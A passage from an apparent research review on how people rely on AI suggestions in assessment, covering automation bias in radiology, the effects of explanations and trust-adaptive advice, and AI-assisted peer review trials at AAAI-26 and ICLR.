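The gap between the columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. We can't tell how much is harm because every mammogram came with a suggestion. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists more trusting, but the study had no group that saw errors from the beginning.

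If these rates held across the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62%. They would have done better by accepting every suggestion, because 70% of the suggestions were right. The very experienced radiologists were right on about 71%, almost the same as the suggestions alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a newer pilot study that used a commercial system and its actual errors. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the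 AI to 39% with it. This comparison is more convincing than the 2023 experiment's because the same people read the same cases both times, though always without the AI first.

Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less when the AI had missed the cancer. Their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI, and stayed on each for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. A conference abstract from the study, *Automation bias in action* (2026), links the shorter gazes to false alarms instead of missed cancers, so it isn't clear which cases they apply to. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain the large fall in detection on their own. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

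The readers did not follow the AI's false alarms in the same way. When it marked a healthy breast as suspicious, they correctly cleared the woman in 39% of cases, up from 21% without the AI. Each mark came with a score out of 100, and the readers may have found a low score reassuring. In one healthy case with marks scored at 35 and 10, six readers raised a false alarm without the AI and two did with it.

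AI can improve radiologists' average performance while making errors more likely on the cases it gets wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) describes another study, published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

### Why experience helped but did not remove the effect

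The most experienced group in the 2023 study averaged over 15 years of work, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published it. They were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced group to be right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An experienced reader gets more information from the image, so she is more likely to notice that a suggestion doesn't fit. She may also be more willing to act on what she notices. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups.

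Experience can't help a reader who doesn't look closely enough to see that the image conflicts with the AI's suggestion. It also helps less when the image is ambiguous, because an expert who is undecided between two categories has good reason to follow a usually reliable system. After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists had reason to think this system was reliable.

Experience may protect assessors more on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. Each group made only 30 of these readings per condition, so the study could have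 missed a moderate effect on the experts.

Experience may also make people less willing to accept good advice. Among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, the near-perfect system raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points for the less experienced and about 11 for the more experienced. But the most experienced radiologists did at least as well as the others when the suggestion was right. Professional assessors might therefore resist a scorer's errors better than novices, but an institution should check whether they also reject more correct scores.

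### Anchoring, saved effort and deference

An assessor may end up with the machine's wrong score for several reasons. Anchoring may pull her own estimate towards that score, as it could towards any number she had just seen. She may look less closely to save effort, expecting the machine to have done the work. Or she may look carefully and reach a different view, but defer to the machine because she thinks its score is more likely to be right or because disagreeing would be hard to justify to her managers.

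Institutions need to know which of these is at work, because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Each explanation makes different predictions about what would happen to the influence of a wrong score if an experimenter changed the procedure:

| Change | Anchoring | Saved effort | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell assessors the number is random | Influence remains | Disappears | Disappears |
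| Ask them to score the item first | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Pay much more for accuracy | Changes little | Shrinks | Changes little |

Measuring how long people look would also help distinguish saving effort from deferring to the AI, because someone saving effort looks for less time, while someone who defers may look as long as ever.

Recruiters spent longer with the 75% system than with the 85% one. Anchoring can't easily explain this, because both groups saw the same kind of recommendation. The difference fits the idea that people put in less effort when they expect a machine to be right.

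Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan varied whether radiologists saw an AI's advice before or after making their own judgement, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms, first without AI and at least a month later with it. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. The radiologists followed these wrong suggestions in 36.1% of cases when they saw them before deciding. When they had already made an initial reading, they wrongly changed it to match the AI in 33.9% of cases.

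Radiologists who had already read the mammogram had done so without a number to anchor them, and they had little effort left to save. The 33.9% therefore suggests that deference matters a great deal. The researchers also call these changes anchoring, which may confuse readers who use the word only for the effect of a number seen first. The suggestion may instead have made radiologists look again and misread an ambiguous image.

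In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained the changes they made after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between an overlooked finding that the AI had pointed out, greater trust in the AI than in their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but these answers suggest that the changes had several causes, even within one small task.

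To separate the causes properly, researchers could show assessors the same wrong score before or after they give their own, describe it sometimes as an AI prediction and sometimes as a random number, and record how long they look at each item. None of the experiments above combined these steps.

### Asking for a score before showing the prediction

Pesapane's results give little evidence that scoring first prevents people from following wrong advice. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, because some radiologists who saw the AI first would have made the same mistake without it. If so, the AI changed fewer of their decisions than the 36.1% suggests, and scoring first looks even less protective. The doctors studied by Srinivasan and Thomason also accepted some wrong suggestions, even after recording their own diagnoses.

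The Milan experiment included only six radiologists, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers acknowledge that its AI also made errors far more often than a working system would. They still suggest that radiologists do an initial reading without AI, record their first impression, and train on the mistakes that AI systems commonly make.

The record is useful even if it doesn't stop anyone from deferring, because it gives the institution a judgement the machine could not have influenced. The 2022 proposal to hide REF predictions until a panel had scored half its articles would preserve such judgements for that half. However, assessors have to do the whole job before they get any help, so the scorer can improve their decisions but can't save them much time.

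### Designs that make people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick decision and prompt people to think. A system can require people to make their own decision first, make them wait for the AI's advice, or show it only if they ask. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI simply explained its recommendations.

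People performed better with the systems they trusted and liked less. An institution that chose its software by asking assessors which version they trusted most could therefore choose the version that helped them least. The result also suggests that assessors won't necessarily gain confidence in a system by using it, since the kind of interaction that makes people check more may lower their confidence.

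The designs helped people high in "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort, much more than others. An institution might thus see its most thoughtful assessors improve while those most in need of help gain little. Buçinca and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how much of this interruption is best, and when.

### Advice that changes with the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested an approach on doctors and on people answering science questions that intervened only when someone's trust seemed too high or too low. The next recommendation came with reasons in its favour if the person's reported trust fell below 5 out of 10, and with reasons it might be wrong if their trust rose above 8.

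When trust was high, showing reasons against a recommendation reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. When trust was low, showing supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. These figures cover only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI. Showing the same reasons every time generally worked less well, and always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

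A pause also helped when trust was high. People who had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer made better final decisions than people who could respond at once. When trust was low, showing the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer had little effect. The message was also untrue, since the system was doing no extra reasoning. People who received the supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may explain part of the effect attributed to the reasons.

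Most of these experiments used a simulated assistant. In another, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM from 2024. Half of them received advice that adapted to their trust.

| | Ordinary LLM advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

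The comparison is less reliable than an ordinary randomised one because adapting the advice may change whose trust becomes very high or very low. The people in the two columns may therefore differ in ways that random assignment did not control for.

The method would be hard to use in peer review. Assessors would have to keep reporting their trust, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate it well from behaviour. Their best estimate correlated with reported trust at only 0.51. Participants also learned the right answer after every case, which peer reviewers do not. A trust score of 9 isn't necessarily too high, either. If the scorer is much better than the assessor, giving her reasons to doubt it could make her scores worse.

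Assessors might also object to a system that adjusts how much information it shows them based on its estimate of their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust, and warn that others could use the same technique to manipulate people.

### When people with AI beat both alone

Even when a remedy works, a person and a machine together may still do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

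The losses appeared mainly in tasks that required a decision, such as choosing between diagnoses. Results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text. People and the AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern. With the 85% system, they did slightly better than recruiters without AI but much worse than the system alone. With the 75% system, which was only a little better than they were, they about matched it. For simple prediction tasks like this, Collins recommends removing the recruiters rather than trying to make them pay more attention.

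His advice would be risky in peer review, where people probably still outperformed the 2022 scorer. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds there, combining the two should work better. But the experiments in which people outperformed the machine may have differed from the others in many ways, and most used systems older than today's LLMs. If scorers come to outperform assessors, overruling the scorer could start to reduce a panel's accuracy instead of improving it.

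## Peer grading on an online course and the effect of explanations

Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed some wrong recommendations and overruled many correct ones. A popular remedy for both mistakes is to explain how the machine reached its answer, in the hope that people will accept good reasoning and reject bad. Explanations can change how much people trust a scorer, but there is little experimental evidence that they help people recognise its errors.

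### Students who received an adjusted grade

Kizilcec (2016) got the idea for the experiment in *How Much Information?* from a university class where each teaching assistant marked a different group of students. Students with harsher markers complained, so the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically. The promise calmed them, but seeing the original grades next to the adjusted ones upset them again.

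He recreated the situation on a large online course where students marked each other's essays. An algorithm combined the marks for each essay and adjusted them for markers who were harsh, lenient or inaccurate. Students also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec treated this as the grade they expected. He randomly assigned 103 students to receive different amounts of information with their final grade:

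- **Low (39 students):** one sentence describing it as the grade their peers had given them, with no mention of an adjustment.
- **Medium (34 students):** a short explanation that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy.
- **High (30 students):** the same explanation, plus each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

On the same page, students rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than 2 points below the student's own.

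| Information | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after a grade close to expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concludes that the short explanation restored disappointed students' trust and that the extra detail undid this. The detail may have confused them, since students with the medium amount of information reported understanding the system better than those with the most. The extra detail may also have drawn their attention back to the disappointing grade.

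The experiment is fairly good evidence that the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied students depended on what they read, but weaker evidence that the explanation raised trust. Disappointed students trusted the system 0.70 points more with the medium explanation than with the low one, while satisfied students trusted it 0.48 points less, so both differences helped close the gap. Kizilcec treats the second difference as no effect and doesn't report a direct test of the first. His statistics also imply that each average in the low and high rows came from only 15 to 20 people.

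A student wants to know whether the procedure graded her fairly, whereas an assessor has to decide whether the AI's score or her own is right. If assessors respond as these students did, an explanation will affect them most when the AI's score differs from their own, which is their closest equivalent to a disappointing grade.

That could be harmful, because the medium explanation gave students no way to check their grades. It described a procedure that sounded fair, and it would probably have reassured them just as much if the algorithm had worked badly. An assessor reassured by a similar explanation might give up a correct score. The students also rated the system only once, so we can't tell whether their trust would have changed with further use.

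### The argument for a scorer that assessors can inspect

*Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022), the literature review that accompanied the 2022 study, makes the case for transparency in the REF. People whose work an institution assesses should be able to check the results and ask for corrections. If nobody understands how an algorithm works, it is harder to check it for bias and to hold its owner responsible for its decisions. Panel members may also need to understand a scorer before they have confidence in it.

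Kousha and Thelwall describe a trade-off between how easily people can understand a model and how accurate it is. A person can follow a single decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, but some of the most accurate methods combine hundreds of trees, and nobody can follow them all at once. A simpler model would let a specialist correct a rule she knew to be wrong, but it would usually predict less accurately.

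They also point out that human panels are not transparent either. Panel members probably base many scores partly on intuition, including whether the research excites them. The REF doesn't tell authors who read their work or what score it received, and universities get only vague comments about large groups of outputs. It would be odd to reject a scorer for being opaque to authors while accepting a panel that is equally opaque.

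This reply is less convincing when an assessor needs the explanation. If two panel members disagree about an article, one can ask for the other's reasons and go back to the text. A panel member can't do this with a program that gives only a number. Kousha and Thelwall accept that transparency would help panel members who wanted confidence in a scorer's output. Whether that confidence would be justified depends on whether seeing how the scorer works helps people notice its mistakes.

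### Seeing how a model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with a very simple model, which predicted the price of a New York flat by multiplying each fact about it by a fixed weight and adding up the results. In four experiments, 3,800 people made their own predictions, most of them with the model's help.

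The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups received the same predictions from a model, but the researchers varied whether they said it used two facts about each flat or eight, and whether participants could see the weights. Any difference between these groups' answers therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model. The fifth group had no model.

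Participants practised on ten flats and learned the real prices. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its weights hidden, although the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd flats, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country, gave similar results.

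Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that these flats were unusual, which almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. In the third experiment, people estimated the prices before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments, although comparing separate experiments is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups.

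Scoring first did little to protect the radiologists in Milan from wrong suggestions, but those suggestions were off by only one category. An independent first judgement may help more against large errors, which are easier to notice.

The 2022 REF scorer used about 1,000 properties of each article, so showing all its workings would probably distract assessors more than showing eight weights did. A brief warning that an article is unlike most of those the program learned from might be more useful. However, panel members are experts who read the whole article, and they may be harder to distract than members of the public paid $2.50 for the task.

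### Why explanations can seem to work

Many earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared eight of them and found that in every one the AI alone did better than people using it. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is this much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

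Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answer the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the influential words in a review or gave written reasons for the answer to a law school question.

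In every group with AI help, people did better than the AI alone or people working without it. Explanations did not reliably help more than showing the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

This would happen if explanations made people switch to the AI's answer more often without helping them tell when it was right. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, such switches gain as many correct answers as they lose.

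Such an explanation would make an assessor who is better than the scorer, like the one in the example of 100 articles, lose more correct scores than she gained. So an institution can't assume that an explanation will help its assessors just because it helped people who were worse than the AI at their task.

Part of the problem may be that most explanations give reasons only for the AI's answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. This made people less likely to accept wrong answers but did not improve overall accuracy. They then explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure, which did not significantly improve accuracy either. Srinivasan and Thomason had more success with reasons against a recommendation, but they showed these only to people who reported high trust.

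### Six designs that did not raise trust

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways of supporting people using an AI to choose suitable meals for someone with diabetes. The 108 participants each answered each of 20 questions three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and then with one of the six kinds of support.

The suggestions alone did not lead people to rely on the AI appropriately. According to the published counts, people gave up a correct answer in 46% of cases when the AI was wrong, and corrected a wrong answer in 42% of cases when it was right. Their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, compared with 78% for the AI.

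Participants rated their trust before and after the whole task:

| Support | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 5.17 | 4.89 |
| Visual explanation | 5.33 | 5.06 |
| AI's confidence and an estimate of the user's | 5.22 | 5.00 |
| User rates own and AI's confidence | 4.61 | 4.28 |
| Questions from the AI | 5.67 | 5.28 |
| Chart of past performance | 5.06 | 4.28 |

Average trust fell slightly in all six groups, although the abstract reports that some designs improved it. Each group had only 18 people, so most of the falls could be due to chance. Only one design had a statistically significant fall, which was the chart according to the results table but the questions from the AI according to the text.

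People who began with high trust tended to lower their rating, while those who began in the middle tended to raise it. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience was calibrating their trust. Ordinary variation in people's ratings over time would produce the same pattern, because an unusually high first rating is likely to be followed by a lower one.

Showing confidence levels had the clearest benefits. People who saw them became more accurate and got better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. Their trust did not rise, so a design can improve decisions without making people more confident in the AI. The comparison is imperfect because the support always came at the third attempt, when people had thought about the question twice. The group also saw an estimate of their own confidence, which may have helped as much as the AI's.

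### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

An LLM can write a fluent justification for almost any score. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) studied how people respond when a fluent justification supports a wrong answer. They showed 205 people 40 questions from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. For 30 of the questions, the answer was wrong and an LLM had written the explanation to make it convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

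| Main reason for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People gave the explanation as their main reason about 65% of the time, and when they did, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. They distinguished the two much better when they relied on what they already knew. But participants chose which reason to give, so these cases probably include many questions they knew the answer to.

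People trusted wrong answers less than correct ones on easy questions, but slightly more than correct ones on hard questions. If assessors behave similarly, a written explanation would mislead them most on the articles they most wanted help with.

Trust also fell a little with use, from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a much larger fall would have been reasonable. The explanation on the screen affected trust far more than whether the previous answer was right.

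Professional assessors know more about their subject than these participants did, and an ordinary AI scorer isn't designed to mislead. But the LLM reports that Langfeldt and colleagues described were vague, so an assessor would find few claims in them to check.

### What professional assessors asked for

In *AI for human assessment*, Arakawa and Yakura (2023) asked two senior assessors at a Japanese company what help they wanted from a computer. The company assesses whether its clients' employees would make good managers. An assessor plays a role, such as a dissatisfied subordinate, in an interview of 10 to 15 minutes, then spends about half an hour reviewing the video.

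Neither assessor wanted a predicted score. They doubted that a computer could judge people accurately, and said they would ignore its score if they disagreed with it. They would also be unable to explain the score to a client who asked. They also rejected simple measures of behaviour, because a candidate who nods often isn't necessarily a good manager. They wanted the computer to point out moments they might have missed and leave the judgement to them.

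The researchers built a program that flagged scenes in which a candidate's face, posture, head position or gaze changed unusually, and showed which of these had changed. The two assessors each picked the ten most important scenes from 20 videos. Their overall evaluations were consistent, but only 52.5% of the scenes they listed were on both lists. The program's top ten included about 38% of the scenes that the assessors considered important.

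Some of its other suggestions were useful, but in one flagged scene the candidate had paused to hold in a burp. The assessors could dismiss that flag at once because they could watch the scene and see what had triggered it.

Six other assessors used a prototype to review four videos each, and all said they would like to use it in their work. Junior assessors became more confident in their judgement when the program flagged the same scenes they had noticed, but did not become less confident when it missed a scene they considered important.

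This combination is risky because if agreement raises confidence and disagreement leaves it unchanged, an assessor will become more confident over time regardless of how good the program is. Arakawa and Yakura did not measure whether the final evaluations improved, and everyone they studied had trained at the same company. The assessors' requests are therefore better evidence of what professionals would accept than of what would make them more accurate.

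### Which information for which task

An assessor has several different uses for information about a scorer, and each calls for something different:

| What she has to do | Information most likely to help |
|---|---|
| Decide how much to rely on the scorer in general | Its accuracy on similar items, compared with her own |
| Choose between her score and the scorer's | How certain the scorer is about this item |
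| Notice something the scorer has missed | A warning that the item is unusual, preferably after she has scored it |
| Justify her score to someone else | Reasons she can check against the item |

Overall accuracy has some experimental support, although Yin and colleagues found that a stated figure mattered less once people had seen the model's results.

Seeing how certain the AI scorer is about each item could help an assessor settle a particular disagreement, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found a benefit, while the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted many wrong diagnoses despite seeing such certainty figures. The 2022 REF scorer's figures tended to be too high in small units, so they could also have misled some panels.

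Explanations are most useful when checking them takes less work than judging the whole item again. An assessor can quickly confirm that a study had only twelve patients, but an explanation that calls the study highly original saves her no work, because she has to assess its originality herself to check the claim.

The 2022 scorer could not have given reasons of the first kind, because it predicted scores largely from citation data, authors' records and common phrases. An accurate explanation might have shown that an article scored well because its authors were widely cited. A panel member trying to judge the article's rigour would then have had good reason to trust the score less, but an institution that measured only her confidence would have counted the explanation as a failure.

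## AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference and the trials around it

In the second half of 2025, the organisers of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave their reviewers AI-written reviews that contained reasons but no score, whereas the 2022 REF scorer had produced a score without reasons. The conference had received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and had recruited over 28,000 people to assess them. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled review written by an LLM, alongside the human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe this pilot and the survey that followed. They built the review system themselves, and OpenAI donated the use of its models.

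### How the AI reviews were produced

The system used GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and worked through each paper in steps:

1. It converted the PDF into text that preserved equations and tables, which the model had often misread in early tests.
2. It examined the paper's story (the problem, the contribution and whether the evidence supports the claims), presentation, evaluation methods, technical correctness and significance, one after another. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work.
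3. It combined the findings into a draft review.
4. It checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and revised it.

A second model then screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language, and the organisers read the ones it flagged. The whole job took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

To test the system, the team used an LLM to plant 783 errors, one at a time, in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The system's reviews caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking the same model family for a review. They caught 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. Another LLM judged whether each review had caught the error, and real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. The test also measured only how many errors the system missed, not how often its criticisms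 were wrong, which a reviewer needs to know when deciding whether to believe one.

According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the AI reviews would contain no scores, ratings or recommendations, and people would make every decision.

### Who saw the reviews and when

In the first phase, at least two people and an AI reviewed each paper. Senior committee members and area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept, could use all these reviews to decide which papers went on to the second phase. Those papers received more human reviews. Their authors could reply to every review, including the AI's, before the committee discussed the papers and made its final decisions. AAAI also planned to give senior committee members an AI summary of the reviews and discussion.

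It is unclear whether reviewers read the AI review before writing their own. If they did, its criticisms could have anchored their judgement, and a senior member who saw the same point in two reviews might have mistaken it for independent agreement. If they read it only afterwards, neither problem would have affected their first drafts.

### What respondents said

Authors and committee members could answer a questionnaire about each review, human or AI. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews (575 from authors and 1,434 from committee members) and the rest were about human reviews. One person could respond about several reviews, so fewer than 2,009 people may have rated the AI reviews.

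| Statement about the AI reviews | Asked of | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I went in thinking they would be useful | Everyone | 57.8% | 16.8% |
| They were useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| This one showed capabilities beyond what I expected from AI | Everyone | 55.6% | 17.3% |
| They would be useful in future peer review | Everyone | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| This one found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
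| This one overlooked points a human would probably have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| This one changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| This one raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Respondents also rated human and AI reviews on nine shared criteria, from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better on six. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). They scored worse on the other three, which were overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

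In 320 written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The system had also done worst on significance in the test with planted errors. Such a review therefore probably helps an assessor more in checking a proof than in deciding whether the result matters, and that decision is a large part of scoring.

Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. One possible reason is that the score in a human review could get a paper rejected, while the AI review could not. But authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, so disappointment over rejection can't be the whole explanation.

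The difference between authors and committee members also makes the overall comparison hard to interpret. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors are generally harsher than committee members, combining everyone's ratings makes the human reviews look worse than they would if both groups had rated them in equal proportions. Committee members' ratings alone are a better guide to what assessors thought, and they show a smaller advantage for the AI.

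### Whether exposure raised confidence

The survey answers are mixed but compatible. Slightly fewer respondents found the AI reviews useful than said they had expected to, which suggests mild disappointment. But most said that the AI had surpassed their expectations, and even more expected AI reviews to be useful in future. A reviewer might be impressed that the AI noticed a faulty equation, find the review too long to help her with this paper, and expect next year's version to be better.

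None of these figures measures a change in anyone's confidence. Respondents reported their expectations only after they had seen the AI reviews, and someone who liked them may wrongly remember having expected to. The totals also don't show how many individuals changed their minds. The share of respondents who found the reviews useful was about 4 percentage points lower than the share who said they had expected to. That could mean that 4% were disappointed, or that 24% were disappointed and 20% found the reviews useful after expecting not to.

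The respondents were also a small, self-selected group. The 1,434 committee responses came from at most about 5% of the committee, and the 575 author responses cover at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong opinions either way may have been the most likely to answer.

Every paper in full review received an AI review, so the survey had no comparison group. Committee members' opinions of AI may have been changing anyway, since many already used it elsewhere. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* article reporting that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. AAAI could have tested whether the AI reviews affected people's scores, decisions and opinions of AI by withholding the reviews from a random selection of papers.

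The pilot is also an imperfect guide to how reviewers would respond to a scorer, because its AI reviews gave arguments without a score. A reviewer who sees a predicted score can compare it with her own, and Lu and Yin's participants judged a model largely by how often it agreed with them. Arguments may be a better basis for trust, because AAAI's reviewers could check a claim about a proof against the paper. But researchers can't calculate a weight of advice without a score.

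In 13.8% of committee responses, the respondent reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation, which is the closest the survey comes to measuring reliance. This figure may be too low, since people can underestimate a machine's influence on them, as one Allegheny screener did. Some committee members may also have answered too early, because the questionnaire for second-phase papers arrived as authors were starting to reply, before the committee's discussion.

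It is also hard to say whether 13.8% is a lot. The natural comparison is how often another person's review changes a reviewer's evaluation, since reviewers often read each other's reviews without changing their minds. Nearly half of the committee responses credited the AI with finding something a human would have struggled to catch, so most of these findings apparently didn't change the respondent's view of the paper, possibly because many were too minor to matter.

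### A randomised trial of feedback to reviewers

A year earlier, another AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), had run a trial with the comparison group that AAAI lacked. An LLM system commented on people's reviews rather than on the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report the results for 44,831 reviews, about half of which they randomly selected for feedback.

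An hour after a reviewer submitted one of the selected reviews, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which she could ignore. The system did not receive her scores.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison isn't fully randomized, because the system sent no feedback on reviews it rated good enough. Even if reviewers updated none of those, they updated at least 22% of all the reviews selected for feedback, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

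The feedback had much less effect on scores. During the review period, reviewers changed at least one score in 8.1% of cases with feedback and 7.5% without, and the average change in scores did not differ reliably between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

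This is the strongest evidence from any of these conferences that AI changes what reviewers do. But a reviewer needs little trust in the AI's judgement of research to follow its suggestion to make a comment more specific. She can see for herself that "not novel" needs a reference, and she loses nothing by adding one. She may be less willing to change a score because an AI disagreed with it.

The feedback probably improved some reviews. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from those where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. Reviewers adopted only about 18% of all suggestions, according to an LLM that compared the versions.

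It is harder to tell whether the final decisions improved, because decisions vary so much between committees that a small improvement is difficult to detect. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, had two committees independently assess about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### What ICLR reviewers thought of the feedback

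The trial did not ask reviewers whether they trusted the system. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people who had received its feedback. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, willingness to use such a tool again averaged 4.49, and agreement that the feedback was relevant averaged 4.51. Respondents were neutral on average about whether it was constructive. They were therefore only slightly in favour of the system after using it in real work, and the survey can't show whether using it had changed their opinion.

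About 78% of survey respondents said they had considered revising their review, and 57% said they had revised it, more than twice the rate in the trial. Either reviewers who acted on the feedback were more likely to take the survey, or some remembered doing more than they had. Chen, Zhong and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, and most respondents were students. The respondents' opinions may differ from those of other ICLR reviewers, and probably differ even more from those of a panel of senior professors.

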